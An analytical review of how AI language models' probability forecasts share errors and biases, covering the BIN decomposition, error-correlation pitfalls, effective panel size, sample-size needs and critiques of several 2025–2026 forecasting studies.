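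In the BIN model, noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and the AI models on a panel can share it. If five models are all swayed by the same irrelevant signal, they will agree perfectly and all be misled. A shared mistake counts as bias if it pushes forecasts the same way on every question, and as noise if it pushes them up on some questions and down on others. For example, a panel that overestimates the chance of wars and underestimates the chance of postponed elections could have an average bias of zero.

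Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the BIN model to language models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events that had already resolved, giving each copy only articles from before the forecast date. The copies differed only in the scoring rule used to reward them. All five rules are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes, but some penalize confident mistakes more heavily than others.

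On 965 questions held back for testing, the original model had a Brier score of 0.1861. The copy trained on the Brier score reached 0.1648, and the copy trained on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, reached 0.1653. These two scores are nearly the same, but the copies improved in different ways. According to the BIN analysis, the Brier-trained copy gained the most information, with little change in noise, while noise reduction accounted for much more of the other copy's improvement. This difference held when the researchers repeated the training of both copies with three random seeds. The other three copies had one training run each, so their profiles are less certain. All the figures come from one base model and from past events, so they could be affected by the leaks that are possible in any backtest.

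The difference between noise and bias matters when someone averages forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging of human forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging several runs or models can therefore help a lot when their noise is independent, but it does not remove a bias they share. Turtel and colleagues suggest that copies of a model trained with different rewards might complement one another in a panel. They did not test this, and all five copies inherited whatever mistakes the original model had.

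### Why similar errors need not mean shared mistakes

A more obvious way to look for shared mistakes is to subtract the outcome from each forecast and correlate the errors of two models. The result can be very misleading because both errors contain the same outcome. The following derivation doesn't come from a published paper, but it uses only elementary algebra.

Let q be the best probability that anyone could have given with the information available, and let o be the outcome, 1 or 0. Each model's forecast is q plus a personal error u. The two models' errors against the outcome are then

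p₁ − o = u₁ + (q − o)

p₂ − o = u₂ + (q − o)

The term (q − o) is the randomness in the outcome. If the best possible forecast gives a team a 60 percent chance of winning a match and the team loses, every good forecaster has an error of about 0.6, even though none of them made a mistake.

For a given q, the variance of this common term is q(1 − q). If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the average is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.167. Suppose the personal errors are completely independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a variance of 0.04. Ignoring the fact that forecasts can't go below 0 or above 1, the correlation between the two models' errors is

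0.167 / (0.167 + 0.04) = 0.167 / 0.207 ≈ 0.81

Two models that share no mistakes can have errors that correlate at 0.81, so the correlation of 0.77 that researchers have found between models on resolved questions is not enough to show a shared bias.

The raw correlation also rises as models get better. If the standard deviation of the personal errors falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the correlation rises to 0.94, even though the errors are still independent. A rising correlation over several generations of models could therefore mean only that each generation forecasts better than the last. The choice of questions also affects the correlation. If all the questions are toss-ups with q at 50 percent, the common variance is 0.25, and the correlation rises from the original 0.81 to 0.86.

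The remedy is to compare pairs of models on the same questions. For each pair, multiply the two errors on every question and take the average. As long as neither model knows anything about the outcome beyond what is already in q, this gives

average of (p₁ − o)(p₂ − o) = average of u₁u₂ + average of (q − o)²

The last term is the same for every pair, so subtracting one pair's average from another's cancels it. Suppose the mean product is 0.187 for models A and B, and 0.167 for models A and C. The difference of 0.020 does not depend on luck in the outcomes. Dividing it by the personal variance of 0.04 gives 0.5, so the correlation between the personal errors of A and B is 0.5 higher than that between the personal errors of A and C.

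This method finds models that are unusually alike, but it misses a mistake shared by the whole panel, which cancels out along with the luck. If all three models are 5 percentage points too high on every question, each pair's mean product rises by 0.0025, and the differences between pairs stay the same. A researcher has to look for such a mistake in the average signed error.

### How many forecasters a panel is worth

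Researchers sometimes convert a correlation into an effective number of forecasters. If N forecasters have personal errors of equal size and every pair correlates at r, the variance of the average error is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single forecaster. The panel therefore reduces error as much as this many independent forecasters would:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Five models with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent forecasters. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to no more than two.

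The formula applies to an equally weighted average, and r must be the correlation between personal errors. Using the raw correlation of 0.81 from the derivation above would count five models as 1.2 forecasters, but the right answer is five because their personal errors were independent. The formula also leaves out bias shared by the whole panel, which averaging doesn't reduce.

The partial information framework uses an almost identical expression, N/(1 + (N − 1)λ), in its formula for how strongly to extremize an average, where λ is the share of information that two forecasters have in common. Two excellent forecasters who have read everything have a λ close to 1 without making any mistakes, so λ can't replace r.

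### Measures from tests with an answer key

Most published figures on the similarity of AI models come from multiple-choice tests. In the test described earlier, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues also studied 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time. Because most of the questions had ten options, choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have produced agreement only 13 percent of the time. In the first test, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

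This measure is useless for yes-or-no forecasts, because two models that are both wrong always agree.

The same paper includes a test closer to forecasting, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human's rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences across models. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. But every difference includes the human rating, just as every forecast error includes the outcome. If the human rated one résumé unusually harshly, all 20 models will seem to have overrated it, so some of the 0.65 may reflect the human's quirks.

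Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent. An older measure, error consistency, divides their agreement above 82 percent by the maximum possible, 18 points. If they match on 91 percent of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

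The paper's own measure, CAPA, has the same form but improves on this by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities the models give to each option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds the products. This gives the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities.

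Goel and colleagues used this measure to show that AI judges give higher marks to answers from models that resemble them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, compared with 67 percent for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent. For all nine judges, similarity still predicted higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Having one model assess a closely related model's forecasting arguments is therefore risky.

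CAPA works badly on forecasts because it can give identical models a low score. Suppose two models both forecast 70 percent on every question, and 70 percent of the events happen. Answers drawn at random from their probabilities would match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time, and CAPA is only 0.14. If both models always say 50 percent and half the events happen, CAPA is zero, the score for two independent models. A model that is unsure between two answers on a multiple-choice test has usually missed something, but a forecaster may say 50 percent without having missed anything.

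Rounding every forecast to yes or no doesn't solve the problem. Error consistency would then compare which forecasts landed on the wrong side of 50 percent. Two perfect forecasters who both know q would be "wrong" on the same questions and get the maximum score for similarity of mistakes.

Liu uses the term "shared-error floor" for the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer, and derives a formula for it. In the simplest version, with M models,

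Floor = (chance that all M models are wrong) × s^M

where s is the chance that a model that is wrong picks the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 60 percent of the time, make mistakes independently, and fall for the most tempting wrong answer half the time. All four are wrong on 2.6 percent of the questions, and the floor is 0.026 × 0.0625, or about 0.2 percent.

In Liu's tests, the floor was zero on competition mathematics, 3 percent on science questions and 14 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu attributes the 14 percent to the test's ten answer options, which limit how much wrong answers can vary. This can't be the whole explanation, since the science test has only four options and a much lower floor. Errors in the answer key may also have contributed.

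On a yes-or-no question, s is 1, and the floor in the example rises from 0.2 to 2.6 percent. If the four models always make their mistakes on the same questions, it reaches 40 percent. For forecasts, even that number would include bad luck, because when every model correctly gives an event a 70 percent chance, they all end up on the wrong side three times out of ten.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a single model's repeated answers would agree on a wrong answer through simple causes alone. The researchers simulate answers in which only one such cause is at work, which is called a null model. The simplest simulation spreads the wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A more realistic one gives each question its own tempting wrong answers, which they estimate from other runs of the same question.

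For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the more realistic simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on science questions and 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics. It reproduced the rest once the researchers also let the model's preferences vary from run to run. For five smaller models with public weights, the question-specific simulation accounted for nearly all of the agreement. But the GPT-4.1 data came from a different testing procedure, so the difference in results may not be due to the models. The simulations also can't show why an answer is tempting, though shared training is one possible reason.

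The approach applies to forecasts, although the percentages don't. One could simulate a panel in which every model starts from the historical base rate and adds its own independent error, then check whether the real panel agrees more closely than the simulated one. If it doesn't, the base rate may explain the agreement, and there is no need to assume a common argument or source.

### How many questions it takes

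Suppose a panel's forecasts are too high by 5 percentage points on average. To find this out, a researcher averages the signed errors over many questions and checks whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain. By the usual standard, the test should have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias and only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The number of questions it needs is

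n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / bias² = 7.85 × (1/6) / 0.05² ≈ 520

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two percentages, and 1/6 is the variance of outcomes around the best possible forecast, as in the derivation above.

| Shared bias | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | About 33 |
| 10 percentage points | About 130 |
| 5 percentage points | About 520 |
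| 2 percentage points | About 3,300 |

Adding models to the panel hardly helps. A single model with individual errors of the size used above needs about 650 questions, because those errors add to the variance. The average of five such models with independent errors needs about 550, and an unlimited number of models would still need 520, since all of them are scored against the same outcomes. With the 94 clean questions in Douven's comparison, a shared bias would have to be about 12 points to be detectable at this standard.

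The test with two forecasts of 70 percent needs fewer questions, because the difference between 84 and 70 percent is large. About 70 questions on which both models forecast 70 percent are enough. If one question in ten meets this condition, the full set has to contain 700. Establishing that two models' personal errors correlate by 0.5 more than another pair's, as in the example with models A, B and C, takes roughly 330 questions.

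The BIN model has similar limits. Satopää and colleagues tested it on simulated sets of 100 questions, where they knew the true values. The typical error in its estimates was always below 0.14 and mostly below 0.05. For an event with an even chance, a bias of 0.14 on the model's scale equals 5 to 6 percentage points. In the main simulations, each group had 75 forecasters, far more than most panels of AI models have.

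All of these numbers assume that the questions are independent. When several questions depend on the same event, the formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. If a question set contains groups of eight, like the eight Senate races, and the surprises within a group correlate at 0.3, each group is worth 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6 independent questions. Detecting a 5-point bias would then take about 1,600 questions in 200 such groups.

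In the Good Judgment Project, forecasts on different events correlated at 0.12 on average, which means that people who gave a high probability to one event were slightly more likely to do so on another. Satopää and colleagues considered this low enough for their model. But the effective sample size depends on whether the outcomes surprise forecasters together, which the correlation between forecasts doesn't measure. If a recession or a war makes the surprises on all 520 questions correlate at just 0.01, those questions provide about as much information as 84 independent ones, and adding more questions with the same correlation can't raise that number above 100.

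## Records of resolved forecasts: how alike the models' errors are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors and concludes that three well-known chatbots act as "a single oracle with noise". If that is right, asking all three provides little more information than asking one.

### Three models and 568 old questions

Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, each with at least 20 human forecasters. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received every question with its background text and replied with a probability. The prompt instructed the models not to explain their answers, so their reasoning can't be compared.

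| Brier score | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| 414 questions left after a filter for leaked answers | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's errors correlated with those of each of the other two at about 0.75. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The standard formula, with a correlation of 0.77, gives 1.2.

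### How much of the 0.77 is luck

A correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence by itself, because all three errors on a question are calculated from the same outcome. But the published scores allow a rough estimate of the correlation that remains after the randomness of the outcomes is removed.

The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score minus the square of its average signed error. Across the three models this is about 0.162, and multiplying it by the error correlation of 0.77 gives a covariance of 0.125. If the Metaculus crowd's forecasts, which scored 0.084, were the best anyone could have made, then randomness in the outcomes accounts for 0.084 of both the variance and the covariance.

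Variance of a model's own mistakes = 0.162 − 0.084 = 0.078

Part that two models share = 0.125 − 0.084 = 0.041

Correlation between their own mistakes = 0.041 / 0.078 ≈ 0.5

With an error correlation of 0.5, the three models together provide as much information as 1.5 independent forecasters. Their errors overlap a good deal, though less than the phrase "a single oracle" suggests.

This estimate could be too high or too low, and the raw figure of 0.77 is consistent with either. The crowd could follow the news, whereas the models had only the background text and their memory. Three forecasters who haven't heard that a candidate has dropped out will all be wrong together, even if none of them reasoned badly. If the best possible forecast from the background text alone would have scored 0.125, luck and missing news would explain the entire covariance. But the crowd surely made some mistakes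 of its own, in which case the outcomes were less random than 0.084 and the models share more than half of their mistakes.

Spiro also compares the 0.77 with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research. That comparison is only fair if the human figures come from similar yes-or-no questions, which the paper doesn't establish. Individual people's forecasts may also be noisier than the models', and noise lowers the correlation between people's errors even if they share mistakes.

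Psychologists have avoided this problem by leaving out the outcomes. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* describes a study in which people forecast 48 matches, each with three possible results. The researchers measured how far each person's probabilities were from those implied by the betting odds, then correlated these deviations between people. Bad luck in a match can't affect that correlation. Pairs that combined an analytical and an intuitive judgement were about 14 points from the odds on average, compared with 18 for two analytical judgements and 17 for two intuitive ones. The same method would work for AI models if the odds are good and the models haven't seen them.

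### A leak filter that keeps the mistakes

Many of the 568 questions had resolved years before the models answered, so the models' training data must have included some of the results. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95 percent. This filter removed 154 questions, or 27 percent.

The filter can't distinguish a remembered answer from an easy one. Suppose all three models give 100 unlikely events a 3 percent chance, and three of the events happen. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the filter removes the 97 questions that resolved to no and keeps the three on which every model was off by 97 points. The 414 questions left after filtering therefore include too many failures, which partly explains the higher Brier scores in the table's second row. The filter also keeps questions that only one or two models remembered.

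The average correlation on the filtered set was 0.78, almost the same as before, and Spiro concludes that leaks did not drive the result. But this check could hardly have failed, because questions on which all three errors are close to zero add very little to the variances or the covariances. Removing them raises both in about the same proportion, so their ratio, the correlation, barely changes.

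The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Under the stated rule, a removed question can have a squared error of at most 0.0025, but the scores before and after filtering imply an average of about 0.024 on the removed questions for GPT-4o and Claude. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, though it is a reason to doubt the third decimal place. A filter by date, like Douven's, avoids the selection problem because it doesn't depend on whether the models were right.

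### Whether the errors have spread to people

A human crowd can serve as a check on AI forecasts only if its members don't copy them. Spiro looked for signs of copying in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, the study compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

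The crowd had moved in the direction of the AI forecasts (the correlation was 0.20). That alone doesn't show any influence, since people and models may both have been moving towards the truth. The study therefore fits an equation with two forces:

Crowd's shift = constant + a × (outcome − old forecast) + b × (AI forecast − old forecast)

The estimate for a was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate for b was 0.023, so for every 10-point gap between the AI forecast and the crowd's old forecast, the crowd moved about a quarter of a point towards the AI. The 95 percent interval for b runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the effect could well be zero.

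The study had only 23 percent power, so it would miss a real effect of this size about three times out of four. By the paper's own figures, detecting it reliably would take about 1,300 questions, more than the roughly 500 that Spiro suggests. With 179 questions, the study could reliably detect an effect of 0.063, which is 2.7 times as large as 0.023, and the number of questions needed grows with the square of that ratio.

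If the interval is right, the crowd moved no more than about 7 percent of the way to the AI forecasts, which rules out a large effect. But the later measurement came only about two months after ChatGPT launched, and the AI forecasts came from 2025 models that nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus also reports a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and a few people copying a chatbot would barely move it. The study therefore helps little in judging how much people rely on AI forecasts in 2026.

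### Fifteen models on questions they had not seen

Douven's paper is mainly about how to combine forecasts, but it also provides stronger evidence of shared mistakes. On the 94 clean questions, the plain average of all 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313 and the median scored 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

The average was also no better than chance at separating true statements from false ones. Among all pairs of one true and one false statement, it gave the true statement the higher probability in 49.8 percent.

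The models' lack of access to the news doesn't explain their poor score. About 47 percent of the statements were true, so a forecaster who knows nothing else should stay near 47 percent and score about 0.249. The models' average forecast did worse by 0.064 because it typically differed from 47 percent by 25 points, and those differences didn't track the outcomes. Independent noise can account for at most 0.017 of this, since the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25 and averaging 15 independent forecasts divides it by 15. The models must have shared the rest, whether they all leaned the same way on every question or leaned together in directions that varied by question. With only 94 questions, the average may have had a little more skill than it seems, but it would take a lot more to change the conclusion.

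Douven then used 160 older questions to train two programs that weight the models. On the 94 questions, a logistic regression, which learns one weight per model, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Nine of the regression's 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast.

Across the 15 models, the size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were from the others', and at −0.08 with its accuracy rank. Douven takes this as evidence that the regression benefits from diversity and does more than pick out the best models. That may be so, but with only 15 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.52 to pass the usual significance test. The weights also come from older questions, and some models had memorized outcomes for these, so the weights may partly reflect differences in what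 the models had memorized.

A search for a simpler rule that behaves like the neural network produced a formula with only two models. With g for the forecast of Gemini Pro and h for that of Claude Haiku, it is

Combined forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − h))

If Gemini Pro forecasts 80 percent and Claude Haiku forecasts 30 percent, the difference is 0.5 and the formula gives 62 percent. If both forecast 95 percent, or both forecast 5 percent, the difference is zero and the formula gives 50 percent. Under this formula, then, agreement between these two models provides no information about the outcome.

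This formula scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as good as the regression. Douven regards this as a strong sign that a few complementary error patterns produce the benefit. Caution may be a better explanation, because g and h lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the formula's forecasts between 27 and 73 percent. The formula improved on the plain average by 0.070, but always forecasting 50 percent would have improved on it by 0.063. Only the remaining 0.007 requires any knowledge of the questions, and even that gain is uncertain because the search used a set of questions that included 48 of the 94.

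The regression's results fit the same explanation. It beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its gains must have come from a minority on which the average was badly wrong, where a cautious forecaster gains most. But caution doesn't fully explain the results. In random pairs of one true and one false statement, the regression gave the true one the higher probability 63 percent of the time, and the neural network 66 percent. With 94 questions, chance alone would rarely produce such rates.

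These results look much worse than an earlier one in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, where the combined forecasts of 12 language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people in a three-month tournament. That study had 31 questions, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Douven adds that the human forecasts were one-off answers from volunteers, which are easier to match than the forecasts of a market where people trade continually.

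### What disagreement is worth

Two other studies ask which models to combine, and both find that the most accurate ones aren't always the best choice. The reason is partly arithmetic. For two forecasts p₁ and p₂ of the same event,

Squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (p₁ − p₂)² / 4

If two models have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.17 and their forecasts differ by 20 points on every question, the average of their forecasts scores 0.165 − 0.01 = 0.155, which is better than either. The improvement is the same whether they disagree because each has information the other lacks or because both are noisy. The equation holds for any two forecasts, so, as Douven notes of a similar identity, it can't show that making a group more diverse will make it more accurate. A model that differs more from the others usually also makes larger errors.

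In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for models that differ without being worse. The researchers work at Mantic, a London company that builds forecasting systems. They tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. They scored all 101 ways to divide five forecasts per question among the models, with at most three from any one model.

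The best combination of five forecasts used two from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi. Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi gave similar probabilities, while those from Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more. Although Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where a 50 percent forecast earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and removing Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1.

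A loss of 1.7 points is roughly the difference between giving the eventual outcome 70.8 percent and 70 percent. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and the researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They trust the order of the models more than the sizes of the gaps, but with so few questions, the order could change too.

The study measures how similar the models' forecasts are without using the outcomes, so it doesn't show whether their errors are alike. Gemini and GPT-5 may be interchangeable because both are close to the best available estimate, or because they make the same mistakes. The pipeline also did its research in advance and put the results into fixed prompts, which could have made the forecasts more similar if the models received the same documents.

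*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, using ForecastBench's records from July 2024 to June 2026 and one configuration from each family of models. To compare models on the same questions, it places 70 models in 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models, each with at least 1,000 forecasts on common questions. It then tests whether two models that are each worse than the best model in their group can beat it together.

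Half of the questions were used to learn a weight for each model, and the other half to test the result. Of 1,121 pairs of weaker models, 315 (28 percent) matched or beat the best single model. At least one pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups, and every group had a pair that came within 5 percent of the best model's Brier score. In 15 groups, a pair came that close even though neither of its models did alone.

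The figure of 11 out of 16 overstates the method's reliability. A group contained about 70 pairs on average, and the researchers identified the successful ones by their test scores. They also used test scores to choose the best single model, but from far fewer candidates, so the pairs had more chances to win by luck. The main test also split the material at random, so related parts of one combination question could end up in both halves. The 28 percent figure is more useful to someone who has to choose a pair in advance.

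With a plain average instead of learned weights, only 6 percent of the pairs matched the best model, which suggests that much of the benefit came from adjusting the forecasts. The learned weights don't have to add up to one. With weights of 0.4 and 0.4, two forecasts of 70 percent become 56 percent, which helps if both models tend to overestimate probabilities. The method did especially well on financial questions, where even the best single models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247, hardly better than always forecasting 50 percent. It did less well on political questions, where the best models scored between 0.075 and 0.111. Peng and colleagues tested whether adjusting each model separately would explain the gains and report that it generally doesn't.

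So the weaker models do complement one another, but it isn't clear that they have different information. Two noisy copies of a single oracle would also do better together than alone, and together they could beat a third copy that was somewhat less noisy, so the study doesn't refute the idea of a single oracle. The small benefit from larger teams doesn't refute it either. The number of successful groups rose from 11 with two models to 12 with three, and was 11 again with four or five. That could mean that most models are redundant, or that a few hundred questions are too few to learn more weights.

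Peng and colleagues also tried a variant of the method that learns weights on the log odds of the forecasts, and this variant could help to settle the question. When the starting probability is 50 percent, a sum of weights near 2 would suggest that the forecasts rest on separate evidence, a sum near 1 that they rest on the same evidence, and a sum below 1 that they are overconfident.

### Whether better models agree because they are right

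As models' forecasts become more accurate, they become more alike, and they should also become more like the forecasts of people who forecast well. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber, *Crowdsourced versus large language models forecasting*, which found that more accurate AI forecasts tend to correlate more strongly with the combined forecasts of human crowds. The authors call this the accuracy-correlation effect.

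A model's forecasts can become more similar to a human crowd's as the model becomes more accurate, even if the two share no mistakes. Suppose the best possible forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the crowd typically misses them by 10 points, and the model typically misses them by 20, with errors independent of the crowd's. The model's forecasts then correlate with the crowd's at 0.78. If the model improves until it also misses by only 10 points, the correlation rises to 0.89. A model that copied the crowd would also become more accurate and more similar to it, so a rise in both doesn't show whether the model has learned to forecast better or is imitating the crowd.

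Accuracy can't be the only reason models resemble one another, however, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also choose the same wrong options more often on multiple-choice tests. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that models outperformed people at predicting neuroscience results but still resembled one another more than they resembled people. Adding a human to a team of models always improved the team when the method of combining their judgments took each member's confidence into account. The teams used three sizes of Meta's old Llama 2, and models from one family are likely to resemble one another, so this is weak evidence about today's models from different companies.

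Better models probably make smaller mistakes but share a larger part of them. A numerical example shows how this can happen.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each model's own mistakes | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Part that all models share | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Correlation between their mistakes | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Independent forecasters that five models are worth | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Error variance of the average of five | 0.016 | 0.010 |

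Newer models make smaller errors, both those they share and those specific to each model. The model-specific errors have shrunk much faster, so most of the remaining error is shared. Asking five models instead of one therefore improves accuracy less than it used to, even though the resulting answer is better than before.

None of the records examined here can show whether real models develop this way. Spiro has three models of similar age, Douven has only 94 clean questions, and Aitchison and colleagues have five models. Testing this would require several generations of models to answer the same live questions at the same time, with the same access to news. It would also require a good human forecast, recorded at that moment by people who hadn't seen the models' answers. Researchers could then use the human forecast to remove most of the luck and see whether the shared part of the models'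 errors shrinks in absolute terms from one generation to the next.

The most informative questions would be those on which the models agree with one another but not with human forecasters. Suppose the models all give 80 percent and the human crowd gives 60 percent on 50 unrelated questions. If about 40 of the events happen, the models' agreement reflects something the crowd missed, and if about 30 happen, it reflects a shared error. Fifty questions are just about enough to tell these results apart, but finding 50 such disagreements may take a set of many hundreds.

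## Errors in one direction: shared biases and their origin in training

On Spiro's 568 Metaculus questions, all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by an average of 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since it typically shifts an average over 568 independent outcomes by only about 2 points. The cause is harder to establish, because several biases can make forecasts too high on average.

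### Six biases that look alike

Suppose a model gives a 40 percent chance that a government will fall by December, when 30 percent would have been right. The model may lean towards yes whatever the question, or stay close to 50 percent on everything. It may also overrate dramatic events, or favour outcomes that its training texts treat as good news. We can't tell which explanation is right from one question, but we can from many resolved questions if we sort them by what a yes would mean, such as a dramatic event or good news.

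| Bias | Forecasts run too high | Forecasts run too low |
|---|---|---|
| Saying yes too often | For whatever event the question names, even if another question names the opposite | Nowhere |
| Favouring good outcomes | When yes would be good news | When yes would be bad news |
| Overrating dramatic change | When yes means a change | When yes means that things stay the same |
| Favouring the status quo | When yes means that things stay the same | When yes means a change |
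| Hedging towards 50 percent | Among forecasts below 50 percent | Among forecasts above 50 percent |
| Overconfidence | Among forecasts above 50 percent | Among forecasts below 50 percent |

Most forecasting questions ask whether something new will happen, so a yes answer usually means a change. When every question in a set is worded this way, a forecaster who says yes too often makes the same errors as one who overestimates the chance of change. The Good Judgment Project worded all its questions this way, so the bias identified in untrained people using the BIN model could be either tendency.

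A preference for the status quo can even look like an overreaction to change. Suppose a monthly figure that is normally 100 jumps to 110, and only a fifth of such a jump usually survives into the next month, so the right forecast is 102. A forecaster who says 108 expects the figure to stay near its present level, but is also overreacting to the jump. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests for this by showing models 40 values of a simulated series, asking for the next two, and calculating the persistence their forecasts imply. The smaller models' forecasts resembled those of people in an earlier version of the experiment.

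Overconfidence about an answer is also different from overconfidence about an event. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models reasoning problems and asked how sure they were of their answers. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percentage points, while people overestimated theirs by only 4. GPT-4o, one of the five, was also one of the four models that Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. On 100 ForecastBench questions, those four models' forecasts were on average only 13 points from 50 percent.

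That caution was not necessarily a bias, since a forecaster who knows little should avoid extreme forecasts. When a prompt told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, their forecasts moved to an average of 20 points from the middle, and their Brier score got worse by 0.030. All of these models are now old, but the contrast shows that tests of confidence on puzzles can't replace resolved forecasts.

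Some biases depend on a question's subject rather than its wording. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Inherent Cognition Biases in LLM-Based Event Forecasting*, wrote 218 questions about six pairs of opponents, including the US and China, and Ukraine and Russia. For each question, annotators marked which side's view a yes or no answer would match. In every pair, the three models in the main test all favoured the same side. Telling a model to answer as an expert in international relations strengthened the preference, and when models debated a question, the preference remained in the final judge's answers.

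These questions have no agreed answers, so the test shows that the models favour one side but not whether they are wrong to do so. If that side prevailed as often as the models expected, the preference would reflect knowledge. To find out, a researcher would have to compute signed errors towards each side instead of towards "yes".

### The same topics, for people and models

Spiro also sorted some of the questions by topic and compared the models with the Metaculus crowd, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The table shows average signed errors in percentage points.

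| Topic | Questions before / after | Three models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +8 | 0 | +2 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7 | +7 | −7 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12 | −2 | +17 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +17 | +13 | +3 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +25 | +25 | −8 |

The models' errors by topic correlate at 0.87 with the crowd's errors before ChatGPT and at −0.28 with its errors afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training texts. That is plausible, but there are only five topics, and the earlier correlation depends heavily on technology, where the models and the crowd both have an error of +25 based on a few questions. Without technology, that correlation falls to 0.55.

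Chance also affects the two columns in similar ways, because both sets of errors contain many of the same outcomes. With 16 questions, chance typically shifts an average by about 7 points, even if everyone forecasts as well as the Metaculus crowd. The models' column appears to cover both periods, with about three quarters of its questions from the earlier one. The models' errors would therefore resemble the crowd's earlier errors more than its later ones even if no bias had passed from people to models. In Spiro's own test, the change between the two periods could easily have been due to chance.

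### Whether the choice of questions is to blame

The main objection to calling the models' errors a bias is that most questions in many collections resolve to no. If 35 percent of the questions in a set resolve to yes, a forecaster who always says 50 percent has an average error of +15 points. One who moves only half as far from 50 percent as the evidence warrants has an average error of +7.5, close to Claude's figure. Neither forecaster favors yes, and on a set where most questions resolved to yes, their average errors would be negative.

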